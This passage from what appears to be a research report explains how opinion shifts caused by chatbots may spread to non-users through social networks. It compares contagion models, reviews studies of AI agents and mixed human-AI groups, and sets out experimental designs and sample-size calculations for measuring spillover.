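This result depends on people strictly following their thresholds. According to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), long ties speed up the spread if people sometimes adopt before enough of their contacts have. One early adopter across town can then start a new cluster. An analyst who knows the average threshold but not how often people ignore it could therefore be wrong about whether long ties speed up or slow down the spread.

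### AI agents with low thresholds

AI agents, programs that can read and respond to posts, now run some social network accounts. If agents adopt a claim more readily than people do, they may help it spread to people who would otherwise have waited for more sources.

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* by giving five language models a choice experiment that people had already taken. All five had lower adoption thresholds than people. The researchers then simulated networks in which 20% of the members were agents based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Support for a proposal spread to 1.14 times as many members as in a network without agents, and use of an app spread to 2.22 times as many.

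In the group of ten neighbours, an AI agent could do what Ben did. Suppose the signs are posts in an online group and an agent with a threshold of one replaces the neighbour with a threshold of nine. Maria's post is enough to make the agent post too, those two posts are enough for Ben and the other neighbour with a threshold of two, and the rest follow, even though the chatbot has convinced only Maria.

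The thresholds in these simulations come from a choice experiment, and the people in the simulated networks did not see real agents. People might discount a post from an account they recognize as a bot. The size of the effect also depends on the decision being studied (1.14 versus 2.22).

An agent's threshold also depends on its instructions. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small language models how many of ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured the probability that the model would accept it too. Agents told to be trusting and highly attentive to others accepted even implausible claims from a single peer. Agents told to be sceptical and independent never accepted any, however many peers had. With the standard instructions, agents needed three peers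 to accept a plausible claim if the peers were experts, and more than nine if they were unreliable. So an operator could change whether an agent spreads claims or blocks them by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a consensus among 30 agents would outlast its cause. They added agents that never gave up the belief, waited until the rest adopted it, and then removed this pressure, but the rest kept the belief. If people behaved like this, withdrawing a biased model would not undo its effect on a town. But much of a chatbot's effect on people fades within weeks, so agents are a poor guide to how long human beliefs last.

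### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put real people and AI agents together in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the members at random, and both members of a pair wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's sentence, and the more similar the sentences were, the more they earned. The people knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in their group.

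Consensus, measured by how similar everyone's descriptions were in the last round, did not rise or fall steadily with the number of agents:

| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Consensus compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 21 | 8% stronger |
| 33.3% | 16 | 23% weaker |
| 50% | 12 | 15% weaker |
| 75% | 6 | 4% stronger |

Groups reached strong agreement both when agents made up 12.5% of the group and when they made up 75%, but they settled on different kinds of description. Groups with few agents chose descriptions such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with many chose lists of triangles and squares, which is how the agents tended to describe the shape from the start. From 33.3% upwards, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards theirs. People in the 75% group also agreed less with the final description, even though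 they had adopted it.

In a questionnaire afterwards, people were more willing to adopt a description if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing. They were less willing if they thought an AI had written it, except in the 75% group. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people in that group conformed to the agents more than the agents persuaded them.

The dip in the middle looks a little like bounded confidence, with two camps too far apart to merge. It could also be chance, since Chen and colleagues ran only one group of 24 at each of these shares. In another group with 33.3% agents, which used a smaller model, consensus was slightly stronger than in the all-human group. So something besides the number of agents must matter, perhaps the model or the particular people.

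Nearly everyone in this experiment used the AI directly. Even in the 12.5% group, where three of the 23 possible partners were agents, a person would be paired with an agent in about five of the 40 rounds. The experiment therefore did not measure how much of the agents' wording a non-user would pick up. Researchers could measure this by pairing some participants only with other people. The task was also to match a partner's description of a shape, and people are probably much less attached to such a description than to a view on a tram line.

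### Choosing a model

For opinions on a scale, the most useful data are how far listeners move and how far their opinions were from the speaker's beforehand. Under plain averaging, twice the distance produces twice the movement. Movement also grows with distance under bounded confidence, but drops to zero at the cut-off. To tell the two models apart, analysts need some conversations between people who disagree strongly. Friends who disagree that much may avoid the subject, so researchers would have to arrange such conversations.

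A weight that shrinks gradually as views get further apart seems more realistic than one that drops to zero at a 10-point gap. In the partisan television experiment, people who had not watched still changed their views somewhat after talking in mixed-party groups. Chatbots shifted the opinions of people who initially disagreed with them by more than the average. Neither result shows how friends respond to someone whose view has suddenly changed.

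For yes-or-no decisions, analysts can compare how often people adopt with how many of their contacts already have:

| Adopting contacts | Independent cascade, $q = 0.2$ | Everyone has a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 100% |
| 4 | 59% | 100% |

Real thresholds vary, which smooths out the jump. If 20% of people had a threshold of one, 16% a threshold of two, 13% a threshold of three and so on, the results would match the cascade column. An analyst could then use either model to predict how far a single claim spreads, but the choice would matter for the next claim, because people with a threshold of three would again wait for three friends. To tell the two models apart, the analyst would have to watch the same people make several decisions.

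Friends also resemble each other. Somebody with four friends who support the tram probably lives near the planned line and may support it anyway, so data from ordinary life can make contagion look stronger than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomly varying how many endorsements each person sees, as Banerjee and Moghaddas did with their agents. The agents' adoption curve was S-shaped, with little adoption at first and then a steep rise, and beliefs spread further when an agent's contacts also knew each other. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite an experiment in which clustered networks had the same advantage among people, and later work that found this advantage only when people are very unlikely to adopt without reinforcement and very likely to adopt with it.

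*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) reports one of the more direct tests of averaging in people. In the study, 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico City played the same game. In groups of seven, they guessed which of two bags the researchers had chosen. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each player got a single clue that was right five times in seven, guessed, saw the guesses of their neighbours in a small network, and guessed again, for about six rounds on average.

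Careful players work out how much new information each neighbour's guess contains, while those using a simpler rule follow the majority of the latest guesses, which is the equivalent of averaging when people can only say yes or no. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were careful players, with wide margins of error.

The difference was clearest in groups whose members have more links to each other than to outsiders. Once everyone in such a group agrees, majority-followers never change their minds, even if they are wrong. Where careful players would have corrected the mistake, the Indian groups kept the wrong guess 95% of the time and the Mexican groups 30%.

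Following the majority is a threshold rule, with the threshold at half of the people a person listens to. Whether averaging or a threshold rule fits better depends partly on what people tell each other. If Maria says that she has gone from lukewarm to fairly keen on the tram, her friends can shift their views a little, but if they see only whether she has a sign, they may not shift at all until most of their friends have one. A close-knit group of non-users could then resist a single user completely, but would hold on to the chatbot's view just as firmly once the group had adopted it.

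Majority-followers also count the same information more than once. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues (2012) in which people double-counted even though they could pass on exact numbers. Three friends who repeat an argument from the same chatbot may therefore sway a majority-follower nearly as much as three independent sources would.

Games with coloured balls cannot test bounded confidence, because they have a right answer and a cash prize, and players have no reason to ignore a neighbour whose view is far from their own. The large gap between the villagers and the students also makes it risky to apply an estimate from one population to another.

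Averaging with some stubbornness is a reasonable starting point for attitudes that people discuss in detail with friends who hold similar views. A threshold model fits better for visible actions that carry some social risk, and a cascade model suits claims that people will repeat after hearing them once. If the data cannot show which model fits best, an analyst should run several and report the full range of predictions. For example, suppose four friends all start at 50 and AI shifts one of them by 12 points. Equal averaging predicts a spillover of 3 points to each of the others, while a model in which people ignore views more than 10 points from their own predicts none.

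## Running experiments when participants influence each other

The models give different estimates of how far non-users shift. An experiment could settle the question, but an ordinary randomized trial gives a misleading answer when participants talk to each other. Suppose that using a chatbot moves a person's opinion of the tram bond by 8 points, and that having all of their friends use it adds another 4. Researchers give the chatbot to a random half of Maria's town. The treated half gain 8 points from their own use and 2 from their friends, about half of whom also have the chatbot. The control group also gain 2 points from their friends. The researchers subtract 2 from 10 and report an effect of 8 points, although opinion would shift by 12 if the whole town used the chatbot.

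A bigger trial would only estimate the 8-point difference more precisely. Treating a different share of the town would not help either. If a share $p$ has the chatbot, users gain $8 + 4p$ points and controls gain $4p$, so the difference is always 8. The researchers would not notice the spillover from the data, because the controls' 2-point rise looks like ordinary drift in opinion. The 8-point difference is a correct estimate of the direct effect here, but it would be a mistake to read it as the total effect.

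Recruiting strangers for a trial keeps treated participants from influencing the control group, but the trial still doesn't measure spillover to people outside it. Velez and colleagues recruited voters from across three states, so few of their participants can have known each other, but they did not survey the friends who might have heard something from a treated participant.

### Why surveys of friends mislead

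Surveying chatbot users and their friends would be cheaper than running an experiment, but it would be hard to tell whether the users had influenced their friends' opinions. Friends tend to resemble each other before any influence takes place, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Stopping Joey would stop Ian only if Ian jumped because of Joey's example.

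Shalizi and Thomas prove that data on friendships and behaviour alone cannot be used to separate influence from homophily based on an unmeasured trait. If Maria and Ben are friends, they probably share some unmeasured trait, such as a dislike of driving. Maria's opinion last month is then a clue to Ben's trait, which affects his opinion this month. Her past opinion will therefore predict his current one even if they never discuss the tram. Adjusting for Ben's past opinion does not remove the problem, because that opinion is only an imperfect measure of his trait.

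Shared surroundings have the same effect. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats them as a separate source of error, alongside homophily. If the local paper runs a story about traffic jams, Maria and her friends may all warm to the tram in the same week.

Researchers have tried to address this by matching people on everything they can measure. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of an online service that matched people on 46 characteristics, but this still leaves out any the researchers did not record. Another approach uses one-sided friendships. If Ben names Maria as a friend but she doesn't name him, her opinion should predict his better than his predicts hers, and shared surroundings could not explain the difference.

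Shalizi and Thomas tested that argument on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people, in which nobody influenced anybody. A hidden trait determined each person's behaviour, similar people were more likely to know each other, and people tended to name friends whose trait was close to the middle of the range. The asymmetry that researchers had taken as a sign of influence still appeared in about 77% of the networks.

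Comparisons between users and non-users have a related problem. In another of their simulations, people started with random choices unrelated to a fixed trait, then copied their neighbours. Because neighbours tended to share the trait, the choices soon became associated with it. Similarly, young people use chatbots more than older people and tend to have young friends. An opinion that happened to spread among the young would therefore be more common among chatbot users, even if no chatbot had mentioned it.

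### Treating one person in a household

The simplest experiment that avoids these problems uses pairs. Researchers recruit couples or housemates, randomly choose half of the households, and give one person in each of those the chatbot. They compare the other members' opinions across the two sets of households. Because chance decided which households got the chatbot, any systematic difference comes from the housemate's use.

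*Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) reports an experiment like this on voting, run before the September 2002 primaries in Denver and Minneapolis. Canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a talk about recycling. People who answer the door may differ from those who don't, and some households never answer. With a placebo, both groups consist of households where somebody answered, so the people who stayed inside are comparable across the two groups.

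According to Wikisum's *Nickerson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the paper, the appeal raised turnout by 9.8 percentage points among those who answered the door and by 6.0 points among their housemates. The effect on housemates was therefore 61% of the effect on those who answered, which is consistent with the 60% in Nickerson's abstract.

Some of the 60% might not be contagion. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017), in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, point out that if Mr. Jones answers the door to a canvasser, Mrs. Jones may be listening in the background. Suppose the canvasser raises Mr. Jones's chance of voting by 10 points, and he passes on 30% of that, which raises hers by 3 points. If what she overhears adds another 3, her chance rises by 6 points in total, and the researchers would conclude that 60% passed from him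 to her, twice the true figure.

Bhatti and colleagues therefore sent text messages, which a housemate is less likely to see, to young Danes before two elections. They estimated that about 30% of the effect reached other people in the household, including parents, but the direct effects were small and they could not firmly establish that any spillover existed. They found no evidence of spillover to parents who lived elsewhere.

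Neither percentage transfers easily to opinions. In a survey of more than 4,000 Danish voters, about 60% had gone to the polling station with another voter, and 81% of those had gone with a family member they lived with. A person can go along to the polls with a housemate without being persuaded of anything, but going along with someone doesn't make a person support a tram line. Election records also let researchers measure turnout without contacting the housemate. To measure an opinion, they have to ask, and a survey about trams may start the conversation they are trying to observe.

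In a chatbot trial, the equivalent of overhearing would be sharing a tablet or having a partner read over the user's shoulder. Researchers can reduce this by having participants use their own phones. They can also choose the participant at random rather than accept whoever comes to the door. *Analyzing Two-Stage Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Basse and Feller, 2018) studies a trial of this kind, which aimed to reduce absenteeism in Philadelphia schools. The trial first randomized households with several students, then picked one student in each treated household.

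A household trial is also limited because it measures only what one user passes on to one other person at home. If people wait to hear a view from two or three sources before they accept it, the trial could find no spillover in a town where widespread use would produce a lot.

### Varying the share of users in each group

To find out how spillover grows with use, researchers need groups with different shares of users. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) set out the theory in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*. In a two-stage design, researchers first randomly assign whole groups, such as villages or schools, to different treated shares. They then randomly choose that share of people within each group. With the effects assumed for Maria's town, the results would be:

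| Share given the chatbot | Users' gain | Non-users' gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| 100% | 12 | – | 12 |

In every mixed group, users are 8 points ahead of non-users, as in the ordinary trial. Researchers can see the spillover by comparing non-users in a mixed group with people in a group that has no users. The last column gives the total effect at each level of use, which matters because use in real towns is far below 100%.

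Here the non-users' gain rises steadily, so testing two shares would have been enough. If people changed their opinion only after several friends had, the non-users might gain 0, 0 and 6 points instead of 1, 2 and 3. Researchers who tested only 25% and 50% would then conclude that there was no spillover.

Airoldi and Christakis (2024) applied this design on a large scale in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments in isolated villages*. They mapped the face-to-face networks of 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. They then gave a 22-month health education programme to a share of the households in each village, using eight different shares that ranged from none to all. In half of the villages, they chose households at random. In the other half, they picked random people, asked them to name a friend, and treated the friend's household. Popular people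 are more likely to be named, so this method tends to find them without a map of the network.

Across 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, selecting people whom others had named as friends reduced the number of households needed to reach a given level of uptake in a village. Effects reached friends of friends, and knowledge spread more readily than behaviour. A fact about the tram learned from an AI might therefore spread further than a decision to campaign for it, although the Honduran families heard from trained educators over nearly two years rather than from an AI.

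Analysts of two-stage trials usually assume that people in different groups do not influence each other. Many also assume that within a group only the share of people treated matters, not which people. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a report on a two-stage trial in Honduran villages, makes both assumptions. The success of treating people whom others named as friends is evidence against the second assumption, at least when researchers do not choose people at random. That success fits the averaging models, in which shifting a popular person's opinion has a larger effect on other people's opinions.

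The assumption that groups are separate is reasonable for isolated villages but much less so for city neighbourhoods. If people in the 0% groups hear the chatbot's arguments from relatives across town, their opinions shift in the same direction and the estimated spillover shrinks. If each person's "group" is their own circle of friends, the groups overlap, so researchers cannot assign each one its own share of chatbot users. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* gives this overlap as a reason two-stage designs may not be feasible in networks.

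Assigning people a chatbot does not guarantee that they will use it. In the covert persuasion trial, 40% of the treated participants never encountered the topic. If 50% of a group is assigned to treatment, only 30% might actually receive it. A person's friends may also affect whether they use the chatbot. Imai, Jiang and Malani (2021) extended the analysis of two-stage trials to participants who do not follow their assignment.

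### Randomizing clusters of a network

People online are rarely divided into separate groups like villages. A company with one large network can instead divide it into clusters of people with many links to each other, then randomly choose which clusters get a new service. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues developed this method, partly at Facebook, in *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013). They wanted to estimate how outcomes would differ if everyone had the service rather than no one.

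A person is called network-exposed to the treatment if they respond as they would if everyone had it. One possible condition for this is that the person and all of their friends have the treatment. If each individual independently gets the treatment with probability $p$, someone with $d$ friends meets that condition with probability $p^{d+1}$. For a person with ten friends and $p = 1/2$, this is 1 in 2,048. If whole clusters are assigned together instead, and the person and their friends belong to only two clusters, the probability is 1 in 4.

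The benefit of randomizing clusters depends on choosing a suitable cluster size. In one of the paper's examples, people stand in a ring and respond only if they and both neighbours are treated. Randomizing blocks of three reduces the variance of the estimate by about 36% compared with randomizing individuals. Blocks of ten are hardly better than individuals, because so few blocks are assigned independently. Randomizing individuals can make the variance grow exponentially with the number of friends people have, but with well-chosen clusters it grows only in proportion to that number, provided that neighbourhoods in the network do not expand too quickly.

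Real friendships cross any boundary that an algorithm draws. In the example with 8 and 4 points, suppose a share $s$ of each person's friends belong to the person's own cluster and the coin is fair. A treated person then has the chatbot in $s + (1-s)/2$ of their friendships, and a control in $(1-s)/2$. The difference between the two groups is

$$8 + 4s.$$

Researchers get the misleading 8 again if no friendships are inside clusters, 11.2 if 80% are, and the full 12 only if the clusters are completely separate.

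Social networks are hard to divide into clusters that don't influence each other. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) reports that in Caltech's social network of 762 people, an average of 64% of the network lies within two steps of a given person and 96% within three. In the University of Chicago's network of 6,561 people, the averages are 34% and 87%. If the chatbot's arguments spread as far as friends of friends, as the health advice did in Honduras, almost nobody at Caltech could serve as an unaffected control while others there were using the chatbot.

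Researchers can relax the condition and count a person as exposed if, say, 75% of their friends have the treatment. More people then qualify, which makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. Ugander and colleagues accept that this trade-off may be worthwhile. But cluster randomization compares treating everyone with treating no one, so by itself it cannot separate the direct effect from spillover. A developer who wants to penalize a system for its effects on non-users needs to separate the two, since the effect on users is much easier to measure.

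### Sorting people by exposure

Researchers can also randomize individuals across one network and then sort them by what their friends received. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) describes the most famous experiment of this kind, which took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million adults saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to report that they had voted. About 600,000 saw the message without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message. The researchers used public voting records to check whether a subset of users had voted.

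They estimated that the message with pictures produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, or four to five indirect votes for each direct one. In Nickerson's households, the figure was 0.6. The people his canvassers reached had one housemate each, while a Facebook user has many friends, so a small effect on each friend can add up to more than the direct effect. Nearly all of the spillover went to close friends, whom people were more likely to know in person.

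In this experiment, 98% of users saw the message with pictures, so nearly all of the control group's friends saw it too. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of one more treated friend when almost all the others have already seen the message. The total of 280,000 comes from adding up these small differences, and it would be wrong if the first treated friend had a much larger or smaller effect than the hundredth.

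*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) gives a general method for analyzing experiments in which participants influence each other. Researchers first define an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts people into a few categories based on their own treatment and that of the people around them. A simple mapping has four categories: the person and a friend both use the chatbot, only the person does, only a friend does, or neither does.

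Comparing the plain averages of these categories would be a mistake, because people with more friends are more likely to have a treated friend. Suppose half the town has one friend each and starts at 40, the other half has ten friends each and starts at 60, and the chatbot has no effect. Researchers treat a random 10% of people. Someone with one friend has a 10% chance of having a treated friend, while someone with ten has a 65% chance. People with a treated friend therefore average 57.3 and people without one average 45.6, a difference of almost 12 points that the researchers would mistake for spillover.

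Inverse-probability weights correct this. The researchers know how they randomized, so they can calculate the probability $\pi_i(d)$ that person $i$ ends up in category $d$, if necessary by repeating the randomization thousands of times on a computer. They then estimate the average opinion everyone would hold in that category as

$$\hat\mu(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,D_i=d}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i(d)},$$

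where $D_i$ is the category person $i$ actually ended up in. Someone with a 10% chance of being in a category counts ten times if they are in it, to stand in for the nine similar people who are not. In the example, the weighted averages are both 50 apart from chance, and the false effect disappears.

Aronow and Samii checked this in simulated experiments on real friendship networks from 144 American school classes, with the number of after-school activities as the outcome. The true effect of having a treated friend was about 0.5 extra activities on average. The plain difference in averages overstated this effect by 0.42, and its 95% confidence interval missed the true value in all 500 runs. The weighted estimates had no noticeable bias.

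The weights can let a few people with rare exposures dominate the result. One student with 39 friends had a 0.067% chance of being treated while none of those friends were. If that happened, the student would count as about 1,500 people. The Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, makes the result steadier and adds only a little bias.

The same paper applies the method to a real programme against conflict in American middle schools. Researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 schools to host it. Within those schools, half of a pool of eligible students attended meetings every two weeks. The outcome was whether students reported wearing a wristband that signalled support for the programme, which almost no eligible student did in schools without it. Among 2,050 eligible students, the estimated effects were:

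| The student's exposure | Increase in wearing a wristband (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| In a host school, but neither the student nor any friend took part | 5.7 | −6.5 to 17.9 |
| A friend took part | 15.4 | 9.7 to 21.1 |
| Only the student took part | 30.5 | 2.9 to 58.1 |
| The student and a friend took part | 29.9 | 26.0 to 33.8 |

Having a friend in the programme had about half the effect of taking part. But unlike the chatbot users in the 8-and-4 example, participants seem to have gained nothing more from having a friend who also took part. If every student in a school had such a friend, an ordinary comparison of participants and non-participants would give 30 − 15 = 15 points, half the combined effect of participation and spillover on participants. The interval for students who took part without a participating friend is very wide, though, so having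 one might still increase the effect.

All of this depends on the mapping being right. If "a friend took part" groups people who had one participating friend with people who had six, the estimate averages over the mix that this randomization produced, and a programme with more participants could have a different effect. The list of friends must also be accurate. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) considers an analyst who uses the wrong network. The estimated effect of one treated "friend" then mixes the effects of everyone on the list, whatever their true relation to the person. If Maria lists five friends and never speaks to one of them, the estimated effect of a friend on her is a fifth too small.

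Researchers who doubt their mapping can at least test whether any spillover exists. They repeat the random assignment many times on a computer and count how often chance produces a pattern as strong as the one they observed. *Interference and Spillover Effects* describes versions of this test that remain exact under interference. Researchers who do not know the network at all need other methods.

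### How many people a chatbot trial needs

Suppose a user's friends receive 20% of the user's change in opinion. The trial by Velez and colleagues supplies the change in users: 0.36 standard deviations after one overt conversation and 0.034 after eight weeks of covert persuasion. The friends would move by 0.072 and 0.0068 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

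$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

people. This comes to about 3,000 friends per arm for the overt conversation and 340,000 for covert persuasion. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the assumption about how much users pass on matters a great deal:

| Share passed on | Friends per arm, overt conversation | Friends per arm, covert persuasion |
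|---|---|---|
| 60% (Nickerson's households) | 340 | 38,000 |
| 30% (the Danish text messages) | 1,300 | 150,000 |
| 20% | 3,000 | 340,000 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 1.4 million |

Measuring friends' opinions beforehand would considerably reduce the required sample sizes. At the end of the covert trial, 1,154 people in the covert arm and 1,412 in the comparison group answered the survey. A plain comparison of groups that size has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, but Velez and colleagues obtained 0.018, probably because they adjusted for participants' earlier answers. The required sample is proportional to the square of the standard error, so a similar adjustment would cut it to about a fifth, or roughly 600 friends per arm after an overt conversation and 70,000 after covert persuasion.

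Recruiting several friends of the same user further increases the required sample size, because their opinions tend to change together. With $m$ friends per user and a correlation of $r$ between them, the sample must be $1 + (m-1)r$ times as large. For three friends and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4.

An academic team could run the overt trial but not the covert one, even with the adjustment. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million emails to enroll 4,423 people. At that rate, two arms of 70,000 would take about 157 million emails, and two arms of 340,000 would take more than 760 million, over twice the population of the United States.

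### A trial that could be run

A feasible trial would start with users and the people they talk to. Researchers recruit chatbot users from many different towns, and each user names three friends who do not use chatbots and are willing to answer surveys. Everyone first gives their opinion on a dozen local and national questions, so that no single one stands out. The researchers then randomly assign each user to one of three conversations:

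- a chatbot argues for one side of a little-known policy question, with the side chosen by a coin toss;
- a chatbot gives a balanced account of the same question;
- a chatbot discusses something unrelated, such as gardening.

The balanced conversation provides the comparison that the partisan television experiment lacked. If the friends' opinions also shift after the balanced conversation, the researchers can subtract that shift and attribute only the rest to the chatbot's slant. The gardening conversation shows how much the friends' opinions would have shifted anyway. Choosing the side by coin toss keeps the trial from pushing everyone's opinion in one direction, and the researchers can score every shift as towards or away from the assigned side.

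Researchers would survey the friends one week and four weeks later, and ask at the very end whether the subject had come up. The main comparison has to include every friend, whether or not they discussed it, because a persuasive chatbot may itself make users bring up the question more often, and with friends who are likely to agree. The comparison also has to include friends who start using a chatbot during the trial, since dropping them would undo the randomization.

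With 700 users and 2,100 friends in each arm, this trial could detect a pass-on rate of about 20% in the comparison with the gardening group, even if the earlier survey answers only halved the variance instead of cutting it to a fifth. Separating the effect of the slant from the effect of discussion would need more people if a balanced conversation also moved friends towards the assigned side. The researchers should recruit more than this anyway, because some participants will drop out.

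After estimating the effect of a single user, researchers could extend the trial to whole circles of friends and randomly assign none, one, two or three members of each to have the persuasive conversation. Under an averaging model, each additional user would move the others by about the same amount, whereas under a threshold model the first user might have no effect and the second a large one.

The result would still describe users who had a persuasive conversation because researchers asked them to. Only the companies that run the chatbots have enough participants to study covert persuasion in ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, could randomize small changes to its model across whole cities, but it would have to survey people who have never used its product.

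## Estimating effects on people who are never observed

A chatbot company has no record of its users' friends. If people average each other's opinions, the company can still estimate the total change in opinion without knowing who talks to whom. It needs to know how far the chatbot shifted its users' opinions and whether people listen to those users more than to others.

### The total shift without a map of the network

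In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the total shift is the sum of everyone's push multiplied by their downstream weight, the total change in all final opinions per point of push on that person. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when high values of one quantity go with high values of the other. Because downstream weights average 1,

$$\sum_i d_i\,p_i = N\left[\bar p + \operatorname{cov}(p,d)\right],$$

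where $\bar p$ is the average push over all $N$ people, with non-users counted as zero.

When Maria's three friends listen only to her and the chatbot pushes her by 12 points, the average push is 12 / 4 = 3. Her downstream weight is 1.67, so the average of $d_i p_i$ is 1.67 × 12 / 4 = 5, and the covariance is 5 − 3 = 2. The total is 4 × (3 + 2) = 20 points, matching the full calculation. Maria would be 8 points higher in a follow-up survey, and the other 12 points are the combined change in the three friends the company never contacted. If the chatbot pushes Ben instead, the covariance is −0.67 and the total is 9.33.

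If every user receives the same push $p$ and a share $u$ of the population are users, the average shift is $u\,p\,\bar d_U$, where $\bar d_U$ is the users' average downstream weight. The network then affects the result only through $\bar d_U$. When pushes differ, the average weight must count each user in proportion to their push. For example, a chatbot might persuade lonely people the most, and they would have few friends to pass the change on to.

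Even a weak correlation between the push people receive and their downstream weight can matter. If 8% of adults each receive a push of 9.4 points, as in the rough ceiling for the US midterms, and downstream weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 raises the average shift from 0.75 to 0.88 points.

### When the weights do not average 1

The result requires that people average opinions with fixed weights, that the push lasts, and that the population includes everyone who influences its members. The last condition fails if, for example, everyone gives 20% of their attention to newspapers that the chatbot does not affect. With a stubbornness of 0.5 for everyone, people's downstream weights then average 0.83. The average also falls if users keep part of their new opinion to themselves, since their friends keep hearing the old one.

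Repeated pushes change the average too. If a writing assistant adds $b$ points to everything a user posts, each point of $b$ shifts opinion by a total of $d_i/s_i - 1$ points. With equal stubbornness $s$, these totals average $(1-s)/s$, the factor derived earlier for repeated edits. An analyst can still use the covariance but must multiply the average edit by this factor, which requires knowing how stubborn people are.

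Cut-offs and thresholds break the result altogether, because nobody then has a fixed downstream weight to average.

### Asking how many users people know

Downstream weight sounds impossible to measure in a survey, but a simple approximation helps. With equal stubbornness, the model gives

$$d_i = s + (1-s)\sum_j W_{ji}\,d_j.$$

If the people who listen to a user have typical influence, their $d_j$ is about 1, and the user's downstream weight is about $s + (1-s)a_i$. Here $a_i$ is the attention the user receives, defined as the sum of the weights other people give them. Attention also averages 1 across the population.

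A pollster can estimate how much attention users receive by asking a random sample of adults, "Of the five people you discuss politics with most, how many have asked a chatbot about the election?" Respondents don't have to name anyone. Suppose the average answer is 0.64, or 12.8% of the five. If 8% of adults have asked a chatbot, users receive 12.8 / 8 = 1.6 times the average attention. With a stubbornness of 0.5, users' downstream weight is about 1.3, and the average shift is about 0.98 points instead of 0.75.

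The approximation overestimates a user's weight when the user's listeners have little influence of their own. For example, it gives Maria a weight of 2 instead of 1.67 when her friends listen only to her. People may also not know which of their friends use a chatbot. If they know about only half of them, the average answer falls to 0.32, and users seem to receive only 0.8 times the average attention. Pollsters could correct for this by asking users how many of their friends know they use a chatbot.

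Questions of the form "how many people do you know who…?" produce what statisticians call aggregated relational data. Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2017), in *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data*, show how to learn much more from them. Their method has five steps:

1. Survey a sample of households, say 30%, and ask five to eight questions such as how many of the households they know had a case of malaria in the past six months.
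2. Collect a few basic facts about every household, including whether it has each of those traits.
3. Fit a model in which two households are more likely to know each other if both are sociable and if they are close in an unobserved "social space". The survey answers show roughly where each group lies in that space.
4. Use the model to generate many possible networks and average the quantity of interest over them.
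5. Use that average in the analysis, in place of the measurement a full map would have provided.

The researchers estimate that this costs 70% to 80% less than mapping the full network. They tested it on 75 Indian villages with nearly 16,500 households, where they already had complete maps, and recovered many features of the networks reasonably well from a 30% sample. They also reached conclusions similar to those of two earlier field experiments without using the network data from those experiments.

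The method gives good estimates of how many links a household has and of how far something would spread from it, which is closely related to downstream weight. It cannot determine whether two particular households know each other, and it works poorly where people have few links. It also estimates who knows whom rather than who listens to whom, so in a study of opinion the questions should be about the people respondents discuss public affairs with.

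### Asking users about their contacts

Users can report whether they mentioned a topic, to how many people, and roughly how many others those people talk to. These answers help to estimate attention to the topic but are weak evidence of whether friends changed their minds, because users may overestimate how convincing they were. Users also forget some of the people they talked to, which leaves links out of the network data. *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (2025) reports that missing links greatly change the estimated influence of friends in Add Health, a widely used survey of American adolescents.

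### Panels and regional comparisons

Researchers have to survey non-users to learn what they think. Repeatedly surveying a random sample of a town would cover both users and non-users, and the average response would capture opinion change that reached people by any route. The survey alone would not show how much of that change the chatbot caused.

Comparing non-users who have many friends using the chatbot with non-users who have few can confuse spillover with the effect of being sociable, because sociable people have more friends of every kind. In an example from *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026), residents with more friends who were adopters participated more themselves. After adjusting for how sociable residents were, the two spillover estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.010 and from 0.051 to 0.028, and neither adjusted estimate was distinguishable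 from zero.

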